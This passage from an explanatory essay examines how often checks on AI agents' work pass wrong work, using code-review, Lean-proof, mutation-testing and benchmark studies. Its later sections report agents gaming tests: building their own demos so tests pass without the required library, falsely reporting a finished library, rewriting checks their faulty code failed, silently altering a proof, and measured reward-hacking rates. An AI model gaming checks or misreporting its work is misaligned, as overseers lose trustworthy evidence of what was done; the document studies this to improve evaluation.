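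Reviewers can be inconsistent or picky, so METR needed a baseline. It had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only about 68%. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the agents' test-passing pull requests would not have been merged. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

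The maintainers rejected patches for several kinds of reason. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed that even the narrower claim that the patch works was false. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests of behavior have practically no severity for these faults, because badly written code can return the right values. Such a patch is a false pass only if the task was to produce a change the project could adopt.

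METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this bar, but the agents' scores were still about half their test scores, so missing finishing touches don't fully explain the gap.

The adjustment isn't perfect. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, since their projects had already merged them, and that would make the agents look worse by comparison. They also worked without the automated tools they normally use. On the other hand, METR told them not to count a lack of new tests against a patch, which favored the agents.

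METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise. METR therefore reasonably doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, but the caveat doesn't make a pass on the first attempt any stronger as evidence that the code is mergeable. The age of the models is a bigger problem for applying the figure today. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the figure may be quite different for current agents.

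"Half" is also a share of the passing work, so it isn't the false pass rate.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has checks that come close to perfect severity, but only for one claim. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could check that much by reading it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four separate grounds:

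- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent proof checkers had accepted the proof.

The proof checkers test only whether the formal statement follows from the axioms. They test that claim about as severely as any test could, though checkers are programs and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers, hoping they don't share a bug. Breitner also wrote one of the checkers for the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

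*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) kept the claims separate in the same way while the work was going on. The page listed each check and its result on a separate line, and on the first evening it showed two checks as still in progress, not as passes.

A proof checker can't test whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn mathematicians about this in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and overlook that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The resulting statement compiles but is false,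 since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares several Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One version omits the requirement that the set isn't empty, which makes it false. That mistake would be noticed quickly, because no proof of a false statement will compile. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are worse, because a proof can still compile. Another version says only that for any given point, there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because the given point itself qualifies. A proof of this version would pass the check but would be no evidence for the real theorem.

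A successful proof is therefore a good test for misstatements that make a theorem false, but it doesn't test for those that make the theorem weaker. This matters when the statement is too long to check easily. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups, and considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does provide some evidence, because if a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one and the theorem would be false. But an error that made the list too long would only make the theorem easier to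 prove.

Some mismatches arise because the code covers only part of the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena discusses 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, so this isn't a false report, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily think the main theorem had been checked.

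Even a formal statement that matches the written problem can be wrong, because the written problem may itself contain a mistake. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. A Harmonic mathematician believed that it was faithful to the published wording, and even somewhat stronger. But Erdős had left out a key condition, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle had therefore solved the problem as published, which was easier than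 the one Erdős presumably meant to pose.

A Lean proof can also leave the accompanying written proof untested. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and the result compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the pass is no evidence for the argument the user wrote.

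Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Lemma 8.6 of the written proof states that a bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of one function is enough to control *m* derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5 because its proof uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that an AI that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result may repair or replace a faulty step, so the code can pass whether or not the written steps are right.

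They conclude that such a pass may offer no confidence in the written argument. That seems too strong for this lemma, since a proof with five extra derivatives gives some reason to expect a similar result with four. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in another proof would still have to check it by hand.

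## Measuring how often a check passes wrong work

To measure a check's false pass rate, an evaluator needs examples of wrong work. Some may be hidden among results that already passed, and the evaluator can also create more on purpose. Even without any examples, testing the finished work on random inputs can put an upper bound on how often it goes wrong.

### Stronger tests for work that already passed

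The developers who fixed each issue in SWE-bench Verified also wrote the official tests for it. They wrote them to confirm their own fix, not to catch every wrong fix someone else might try. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests, at a cost of about $1,250 for all 500 tasks, and ran them on patches from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025.

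The work has two stages. In the first, the model extends the official tests:

1. It reads the issue, the official fix and the official tests, and writes further tests that include unusual inputs.
2. It looks for new tests that demand some accidental feature of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program works out which lines of code the fix affects, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

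In the second stage, the model tries to alter the official fix so that it is wrong but still passes the tests. Three AI judges vote on whether the altered version behaves differently from the official fix. If they decide it does, the model writes a test to catch it. In one task, a program that reads data files had to accept commands in any mix of capitals and small letters, including the word "NO" for a missing value. The altered fix accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because no existing test used mixed case.

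The 30 agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the official tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). One rejected patch was for Django's "Save as new" button. The button creates a new record, so it should appear for anyone with permission to add records. The patch showed it only to users who could both add and change records, and the official tests didn't include a user who could only add them.

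### Turning that share into a false pass rate

The 19.78% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, not the false pass rate. Calculating that rate also requires counting the wrong patches that the official tests caught. SWE-ABS doesn't report the false pass rate, but we can calculate it from the paper's scores.

The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. If the stronger tests are right, its work was wrong on 37.8% of the tasks. The official tests had caught 21.2 points of that and passed the other 16.6. Their false pass rate for this agent is therefore 16.6 ÷ 37.8, or about 44%, and their severity is about 0.56. In whole tasks, 83 of 189 wrong patches had passed. The general formula is:

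False pass rate = (old score − new score) ÷ (100% − new score)

The same calculation works for the other agents. The last three rows are models working with only a command line:

| Agent | Official tests | Stronger tests | Share of passes that were wrong | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21% | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 16% | 35% |
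| Top 30 agents together | 73.6% | 59.0% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

The official tests are the same in every row, but their false pass rate ranges from 3% to 44%. This is likely because weak agents often fail in ways that almost any test would catch, while strong agents' failures tend to be nearly correct. In the earlier example of one check and two airline agents, the check had the same false pass rate for both, but a real check's rate may differ between agents.

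GPT-4o's passes are still less trustworthy than TRAE's, with 72% right against 79%, because its base rate is so much lower.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with more severe tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent scored 46%, the stronger tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison slightly overstates the drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because the sample left out tasks that no agent had passed, and those have no passes to overturn.

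### Whether the stronger tests are right

All of these rates assume that the stronger tests judged every patch correctly. A lower score doesn't establish that. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can never increase the number that pass. Tests that rejected patches at random would also lower the score, and so would seem to expose false passes.

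Some of the new tests in SWE-ABS were too strict. A manual inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 with tests that required something specific to the official fix. In one, the official fix for pytest cut displayed values off at 42 characters, and a new test enforced that limit although the issue didn't call for one. Yu, Cao and their colleagues rewrote or removed these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections, but 501 of those rejections still come from the same 53 tasks. Without them, 1,683 remain, and the false pass rate for the top 30 agents drops from 36% to 30%.

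The paper also sorts 100 rejected patches by type of error. It has no category for correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected, so it can't show how common those are. Some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, 25 patches pass a database password along without converting it to text, so a password stored as a number causes an error. Whether that is a fault depends on whether Django should accept numeric passwords.

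Wu and colleagues review an audit that shows how large this uncertainty can get. The auditors took 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, ran each alongside the official fix on newly generated inputs, and found that 260 behaved differently from the fix. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Depending on the uncertain cases, the share of examined patches that are wrong could be from 29% to 95%.

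Stronger tests also miss some wrong work. In the same audit, the projects' own full test suites rejected 68 of the 877 patches, but the comparison with the official fix flagged only 45 of those 68. Wrong work that passes both the old and new tests is counted as correct, which makes the old tests look more severe than they are.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, used GPT-4o to write extra tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the official fix. Two of the researchers then reviewed the differences. The team found inadequate tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. The program that reads the test logs could also mistake a comment for the name of a test, and correcting such errors exposed 79 wrong patches. With both corrections, the score of the top agent at the time fell from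 55.0% to 53.6%, which implies a false pass rate of only 3%.

The gap comes mainly from the tests used to recheck the patches, although the agents also differed. SWE-ABS reports that UTBoost rejects only 105 of the newer set of 11,041 patches, which gives the official tests a false pass rate of 2.6% and a severity of 97%. When the SWE-ABS tests are used to recheck the same patches, the official tests' severity is 64%. If the SWE-ABS rejections are correct, 64% is closer to the true severity, and even that may be too high.

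The official tests can also fail correct patches, which affects the measured false pass rate. Wu and colleagues describe an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that found tests that required a particular implementation or details the issue never mentioned. TRAE failed 106 tasks under the official tests. If 20 of those patches were correct, the false pass rate for its work would be 83 ÷ 169, or 49%.

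### Planting faults

An evaluator can create wrong work instead of searching for it. In mutation testing, a program makes many altered copies of working code, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a plus sign turned into a minus. The test suite's mutation score is the percentage of mutants it detects. If the mutants are a fair sample of the ways the work could be wrong, the mutation score is the suite's severity.

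The method also works outside code. An airline could copy its database, then delete the refund from some finished cases in the copy, halve the amount in others and change the card in the rest. It could then count how many of these errors its payment lookup catches.

The easiest fault to use is the original bug, because nobody has to plant it. A check on a repair should fail on the unrepaired code. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes a common form of this requirement, in which a test must fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix. It adds that a test can meet the requirement and still cover only one of the ways the problem shows up. The official test for the Django flush issue met the requirement but still passed a patch that left the flush function useless.

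In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) planted faults in code that agents had written for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks and that had passed the official tests. The official tests caught 77.1% of the 1,962 mutants (the faulty versions), which gives a false pass rate of 22.9%. Tests that the agents had added caught 68.1%, and the older tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

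The 77.1% average combines two very different situations. Goel and colleagues also removed each block of the agents' code in turn and reran the official tests. When removing a block made the tests fail, they caught 83.4% of the mutants planted in it. When the tests still passed, they caught only 31.2%. Tests that pass without a block can be expected to miss many faults in it, but an agent may well have put something important there, and a mistake in it would probably get through.

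Some mutants aren't faults. One that GPT-5 wrote for SWE-ABS differed from the official fix only by a missing comment, so no test could have caught it. Counting such mutants as misses makes a check look worse than it is. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no general procedure can identify them all, but that they are usually a negligible share of mutants.

### Whether planted faults resemble real mistakes

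The official SWE-bench Verified tests have a severity of about 77% against planted faults and about 64% against the real failures of the top 30 agents, as identified using the SWE-ABS tests. The different kinds of fault probably explain part of the gap, but the two studies also used different agents and sets of tasks, which could contribute to it.

Goel and colleagues generated 96,790 possible mutants before choosing which to run. About 43% changed an argument in a function call, 20% changed a piece of text, and 13% swapped an operator. By contrast, of the 100 wrong patches that the SWE-ABS researchers sorted, 47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete fixes, and only 14 had errors in data types, boundaries or counting. A mutant that changes one detail of a complete fix is a poor imitation of a patch that misses a case the agent never thought of.

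Mutation testing depends on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this assumption in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared two versions of the test suite that differed only in the test that exposed the fault. They found the coupling effect for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no connection with mutants.

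*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) is less encouraging. It compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found that about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. Both studies examined mistakes that human programmers made. Agents may make different ones, so a high mutation score is weaker evidence of severity than it appears, although a low score is still a good reason to distrust the check.

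Planted faults can also be too hard to find. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites earlier research in which hand-planted faults made test suites look worse at catching real faults than they were. This risk is greater when somebody picks faults because the tests miss them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes giving an AI model the existing tests so that it can create faults they miss, much as the second stage of SWE-ABS does. This is a good way to find gaps, but it can't estimate how often the tests miss a fault, because it favors faults they are likely to miss.

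Tests can score high on well-chosen mutants and still miss a whole category of inputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 14,320 AI-written tests for Java functions. Where a function could receive a null, meaning no value, the tests tried one in only 34.8% of cases. They tried negative numbers in 23.8%. Shi and colleagues point out that a mutation score of 90% wouldn't show whether the tests had tried such inputs.

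Publishing a separate score for each kind of fault lets an evaluator recalculate the overall severity whenever the agent's mix of failures changes. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports such scores for faults planted in the agent itself, with one score each for changes to its prompt, tools, model and context.

### Random trials

An evaluator who has no wrong work to try the check on may still be able to test the finished work many times. Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates refunds for an airline. The airline draws past bookings at random, has somebody calculate each refund by hand, and finds that the program got every one right. The claim to test is that the program gets less than some share *p* of bookings wrong.

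If that claim is false, the program goes wrong on at least a share *p*. A random booking then comes out right with a probability of at most 1 − *p*, and *n* independent bookings all come out right with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Mayo and Spanos's definition, the claim therefore passes with a severity of:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Inputs tried, all correct | Severity for "wrong on less than 20%" | For "less than 5%" | For "less than 1%" |
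|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 59 | over 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 299 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.95 |

A program that is wrong on one booking in twenty would still produce ten correct results out of ten 60% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if all *n* results are correct, the claim that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n* has a severity of 0.95.

If one of the 59 bookings is wrong, the severity of "less than 5%" drops from 0.95 to 0.80. The airline would need 93 bookings with only one wrong to get back to 0.95.

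The formula requires the inputs to be independent random draws from the population that the claim is about, and an ordinary test suite isn't a random sample. In the pull-request case, where the agent pushed its work to the wrong branch, 225 tests passed. Setting *n* to 225 would give a severity above 0.9999 for the claim "wrong on less than 5%", even though a programmer had chosen the tests and none of them could have detected the wrong branch.

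Hand-picked tests can be better than random ones. Someone who knows that programs often fail on a fare of zero will try it at once, while 299 random bookings might not include one. The formula can't measure that skill. It is also little help with rare errors. If the program goes wrong on one booking in 10,000, a random sample of 59 has about a 0.6% chance of including a booking that fails.

### When the task happens only once

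All of these methods seem to need repetition, but many tasks happen only once, and one could object that a false pass rate means nothing for them. Suppose a company asks an agent to move 40,000 customer records into a new database. Nobody will repeat the move, and there is no collection of failed moves on which to measure a check's false pass rate.

A single task can have many parts, which provides part of the answer. The company can compare 59 randomly chosen records with the originals. If all 59 match, the claim that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong has passed with severity 0.95, without any history of earlier moves. But that limit still allows errors for nearly 2,000 of the 40,000 customers. Lowering it to 40 customers would take a sample of nearly 3,000 records. The sample also covers only errors that show up in individual records, so it can't reveal that the agent didn't set up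 the nightly backup.

The company could instead borrow a false pass rate from similar work. But any single case belongs to many groups with different rates, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. For a TRAE patch to Sphinx, one of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the company could use the rate for all 30 top agents or for TRAE alone. The official tests pass 36% of the wrong patches from all 30 agents, but 44% of TRAE's. The project matters too, since the SWE-ABS tests overturned at least one pass on 35 of 44 Sphinx tasks but only 9 of 32 scikit-learn tasks. The best match would be TRAE's wrong patches for Sphinx, but there are at most 44 of those, too few for a precise rate.

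A check's rates can also change when it is used on new work. Wu and colleagues cite PATCH-SIM, a program that judges patches by how much they change the way existing tests run. In its original evaluation, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches, a severity of 56%, and kept all 29 correct ones. On a later collection, it rejected 210 of 493 wrong patches, or 43%, and 3 of the 10 correct ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a checker tuned on small edits needs retesting before anyone uses it to certify an agent's larger ones. A rate measured on other work is still better than a guess, if whoever uses it says what work it came from and gives a range.

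Sometimes an argument about how the check works can replace the rate, as when Gao showed from a single patch that the Django flush test can't catch a flush at the wrong moment. Such an argument can show that a check has practically no severity against one error or very high severity against another, but it can't show how common either error is. It also doesn't cover errors that nobody has thought of.

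For the database move, the company could work out that counting the records would detect any net loss of records but could never detect that two customers' addresses had been swapped. It would then know to use its 59 comparisons to check addresses.

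## Checks that the agent can see, write or repeat

The company that moved its 40,000 customer records could pick its 59 comparisons after the agent had finished. If the agent had seen the selection in advance, 59 matches would be much weaker evidence about the other 39,941 records. A check's false pass rate depends on which failures reach it, and an agent that can respond to the check can change which ones do. The agent might see the check beforehand, write the check itself, or keep trying until something passes.

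### How selection changes an error rate

Researchers can also choose what to test and what to report after seeing their data. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) gives an example. A researcher runs three tests, each with a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and reports only the one that found something. A reader would assume an error rate of 5%. But if none of the effects exists and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test finds something is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The minimum severity drops from 0.95 to 0.86.

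Choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data has a similar effect. Someone who compares a new drug with an old one could wait to see which patients lived longer and then test only for a difference in that direction. Because a difference in either direction could have counted as a finding, the chance of a false finding is twice what it would be if the direction had been chosen in advance. *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* doubles the significance level to correct for this "selection effect".

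Collecting data until the result looks significant also raises the error rate. The rate rises fairly slowly because each new test reuses the earlier data. Testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches gives a false finding about 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten independent tests.

Critics complain that taking stopping rules into account makes evidence depend on intentions "locked up in the scientist's head". Mayo and Spanos reply that a stopping rule changes how often the procedure errs, whatever anybody intended. Repeated checks are easier to count for an agent than for a researcher, because a complete trajectory shows how many times the agent ran the check.

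### When the agent can see the check

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a web data table with sortable and resizable columns for a different programming framework. The agents had to deliver the table as a library that other developers could build into their own applications. The check was 222 automated tests of how the table behaves in a browser. A library does nothing in a browser by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library.

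GitHub's Copilot did the job 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. Agents with access to the tests could run them any number of times, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Access, with a warning not to treat the tests as the goal | 6 | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
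| Access, with looser instructions | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

The last column comes from inspecting four parts of the table, such as sorting and column resizing. In seven of the twelve runs with access, the demo contained its own version of at least one part, and the library's version was unused or didn't exist. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the library's code. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 failed in a Claude run whose demo used the library. Another GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with no library at all, but its final report described a finished reimplementation.

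If a pass means passing at least 221 of the 222 tests, all eleven runs in which the agent used the tests passed, including the seven that produced a defective library. These passes therefore had zero severity for the claim that the agent had delivered a working library. But all six incomplete libraries from agents without access to the tests failed by the same standard.

Part of that difference comes from who built the demo. The agents without access didn't make one, so Ma and colleagues connected each library to the tests, and the tests ran on the library's own code. The agents with access built their own demos, and the tests passed whenever the demo worked. An evaluator who wants to test a library should therefore supply the application that uses it.

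The single score of 161 came from an agent that had access to the tests but never ran them. Its library was genuine but incomplete, like those from agents without access. This suggests that the problem comes from working toward the tests rather than from having access to them, but it is only one run. The experiment covers one task and two models, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behavior is.

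In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured false passes on a larger scale. They took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, for instance by altering one expected answer. They told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong. No correct program can pass these tests, so every pass is a false pass.

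GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, so the tests had a severity of 24% for that agent. It passed only 2.9% of another set of tasks, made from LiveCodeBench programming puzzles. An agent might trust the test over the instructions in good faith, since real instructions can also be out of date. The pass is still false in that case, although the motive matters for judging the agent.

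The wording of the prompt changed the results. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and point out faulty tests, so the severity of the same tests rose from 8% to 99%. On the SWE-bench version, stricter instructions lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent an explicit way to hand a task back to a human lowered the rate much further, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

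These rates apply to tasks that honest work can't pass. An agent that can do an ordinary task has less reason to produce a false pass, so 76% would be far too high an estimate for everyday use.

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. Anthropic has since run tests with its own impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the results, reports false pass rates of 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. When the prompt discouraged such passes, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the model's rates of successful cheating in training were at or near the lowest of any recent model.

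Not every developer's models have followed that trend. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. The Decoder reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts at cheating. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

### When the agent writes the check

In Ma and colleagues' study, the agents without access to the browser tests wrote their own unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. Their libraries still lacked 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviors. One agent considered testing in a real browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

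*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 291 tasks from 13 Python projects to test whether an agent can write a check for a written requirement. Each task gives the agent one requirement and some code that may or may not meet it. The evaluators then run the agent's check on a correct version of the code, a version that violates the requirement, and other versions that meet it but are written differently.

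When the code shown to the agents was correct, their checks missed the violation on 18% to 35% of tasks, depending on the agent. The checks also rejected at least one acceptable version on 15% to 27% of tasks, often because they tested for a code detail that wasn't in the requirement. The best agent's checks classified every version correctly on only 63% of tasks.

An agent that checks its own work is in a different position, because if the work is wrong, the agent writes the check while looking at faulty code. Zhong, Chen and colleagues tried this on 100 of the tasks by showing the agents the faulty version. Combining the two experiments shows how an agent's check treats the code it was written for:

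| Model | Passes the code shown, when correct | Passes the code shown, when faulty | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 22% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 33% | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 56% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 67% | 1.4 |

Claude Opus 5's checks caught 33% of violations when it wrote them after seeing faulty code, and 66% of the same violations when it had seen correct code. A pass from a check with a severity of 33% barely changes the odds that the work is right. The gap probably arises from how agents react when the code they have seen fails a new check. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 mostly concluded that the check was wrong and changed it, while GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly concluded that the code was wrong.

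After seeing faulty code, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead wrote checks that were too strict. The checks added conditions that weren't in the requirement, so they rejected the correct version more often. The rate rose from 4% to 29% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 15% to 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

More test inputs wouldn't fix most of the missed violations. Zhong, Chen and colleagues reran the checks that had missed a violation, using inputs known to expose it. About three quarters of the misses by Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained, because the check tested the wrong thing or set too weak a requirement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, about two thirds of the misses disappeared.

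The violations were harder to catch than average, since the researchers kept only those that the projects' own tests had missed. But the agents hadn't written the faulty code. An agent that misread the requirement when it wrote the code may misread it the same way when it writes the check, and this experiment can't measure that.

### When the agent retries until it passes

Suppose a check passes 10% of wrong attempts, and an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, all of them wrong. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the agent stops at the first pass and reports it, the severity of the whole procedure is about 35%, though the severity of the check alone is 90%. To keep the overall false pass rate at 10% over ten attempts, the check could pass only about 1% of wrong attempts.

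This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the agent resubmits identical work to a program that always gives the same verdict, ten tries are no more likely to pass than one. An AI judge whose verdict on the same work varies is riskier, because the agent can get a false pass by resubmitting it.

Engineers could fairly object that they routinely rerun tests until they pass, and that this is how software gets finished. They learn what to fix from each failed test, so the tenth attempt is usually better than the first.

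The objection is right about the work, as an example with 100 tasks shows. An agent gets 50 of them right on the first attempt. The check passes all finished work and 10% of unfinished work, so 45 tasks fail it. With blind retries, the agent never gets the other 50 right. With useful feedback, it correctly finishes 40 of the 45 failed tasks on its second attempt and keeps trying the last five.

| Procedure | Tasks done | False passes | Share of passes in which the task is done | False pass rate of the procedure |
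|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50 | 5 | 91% | 10% |
| Up to ten blind attempts | 50 | 33 | 61% | 65% |
| Up to ten attempts with useful feedback | 90 | 8 | 92% | about 80% |

With useful feedback, a pass is as trustworthy as it was after one attempt, and the agent finishes 40 more tasks. But the procedure has a severity of only about 20%, because most of the ten tasks that remain undone eventually pass. The engineer can trust most of these passes because the agent usually finishes the work, not because the last test run would have exposed a failure. If the next batch contains more tasks that the agent can't do, false passes will increase and the check will give little warning.

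Real feedback can help agents find false passes as well as correct solutions. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. At those rates, retries would add more passes on ordinary tasks than on impossible ones if fewer than three in eight tasks were impossible. That is a reasonable trade-off for a developer who wants working software, provided that whoever reads the final "passed" knows about the retries.

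### Hiding the check, fixing it and recording every attempt

Hiding the check is the most direct remedy. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini hid the tests, false passes on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on ordinary tasks, but it prevented only some of the false passes.

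Hiding the code of a check isn't enough if the agent still gets the results. One agent in *Building to the Test* ran the browser tests 114 times and could see from each run which behaviors were still missing. Agents may also guess that a check exists. Anthropic found that at the start of training, Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader in most of the longer coding tasks, even when the prompt didn't mention one. Anthropic doesn't think this usually led the model to exploit the grader, but an evaluator can't assume that an unannounced check will surprise the agent.

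Fixing the check in advance prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the result. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of website-building tasks, freezes its checks before any agent starts and keeps its reference solutions out of agents' reach. In earlier testing, the checks passed all 479 correct reference versions and failed all 479 deliberately wrong ones. That perfect score was guaranteed, because a task was admitted only if its checks gave these results. The paper does not present it as an estimate of the checks' accuracy on agents' work.

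Scientists use a similar safeguard called preregistration, publishing a time-stamped plan before they collect data. Rubin argues that this doesn't help anyone evaluate severity as Popper understood it. Popper measured severity as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. This ratio doesn't depend on how the researcher chose the hypothesis or how many other tests went unreported. On Rubin's reading, even Popper's demand for sincere tests doesn't concern the researcher's motives. Other scientists judge from public information whether the evidence was unexpected and whether a serious rival theory predicted something different.

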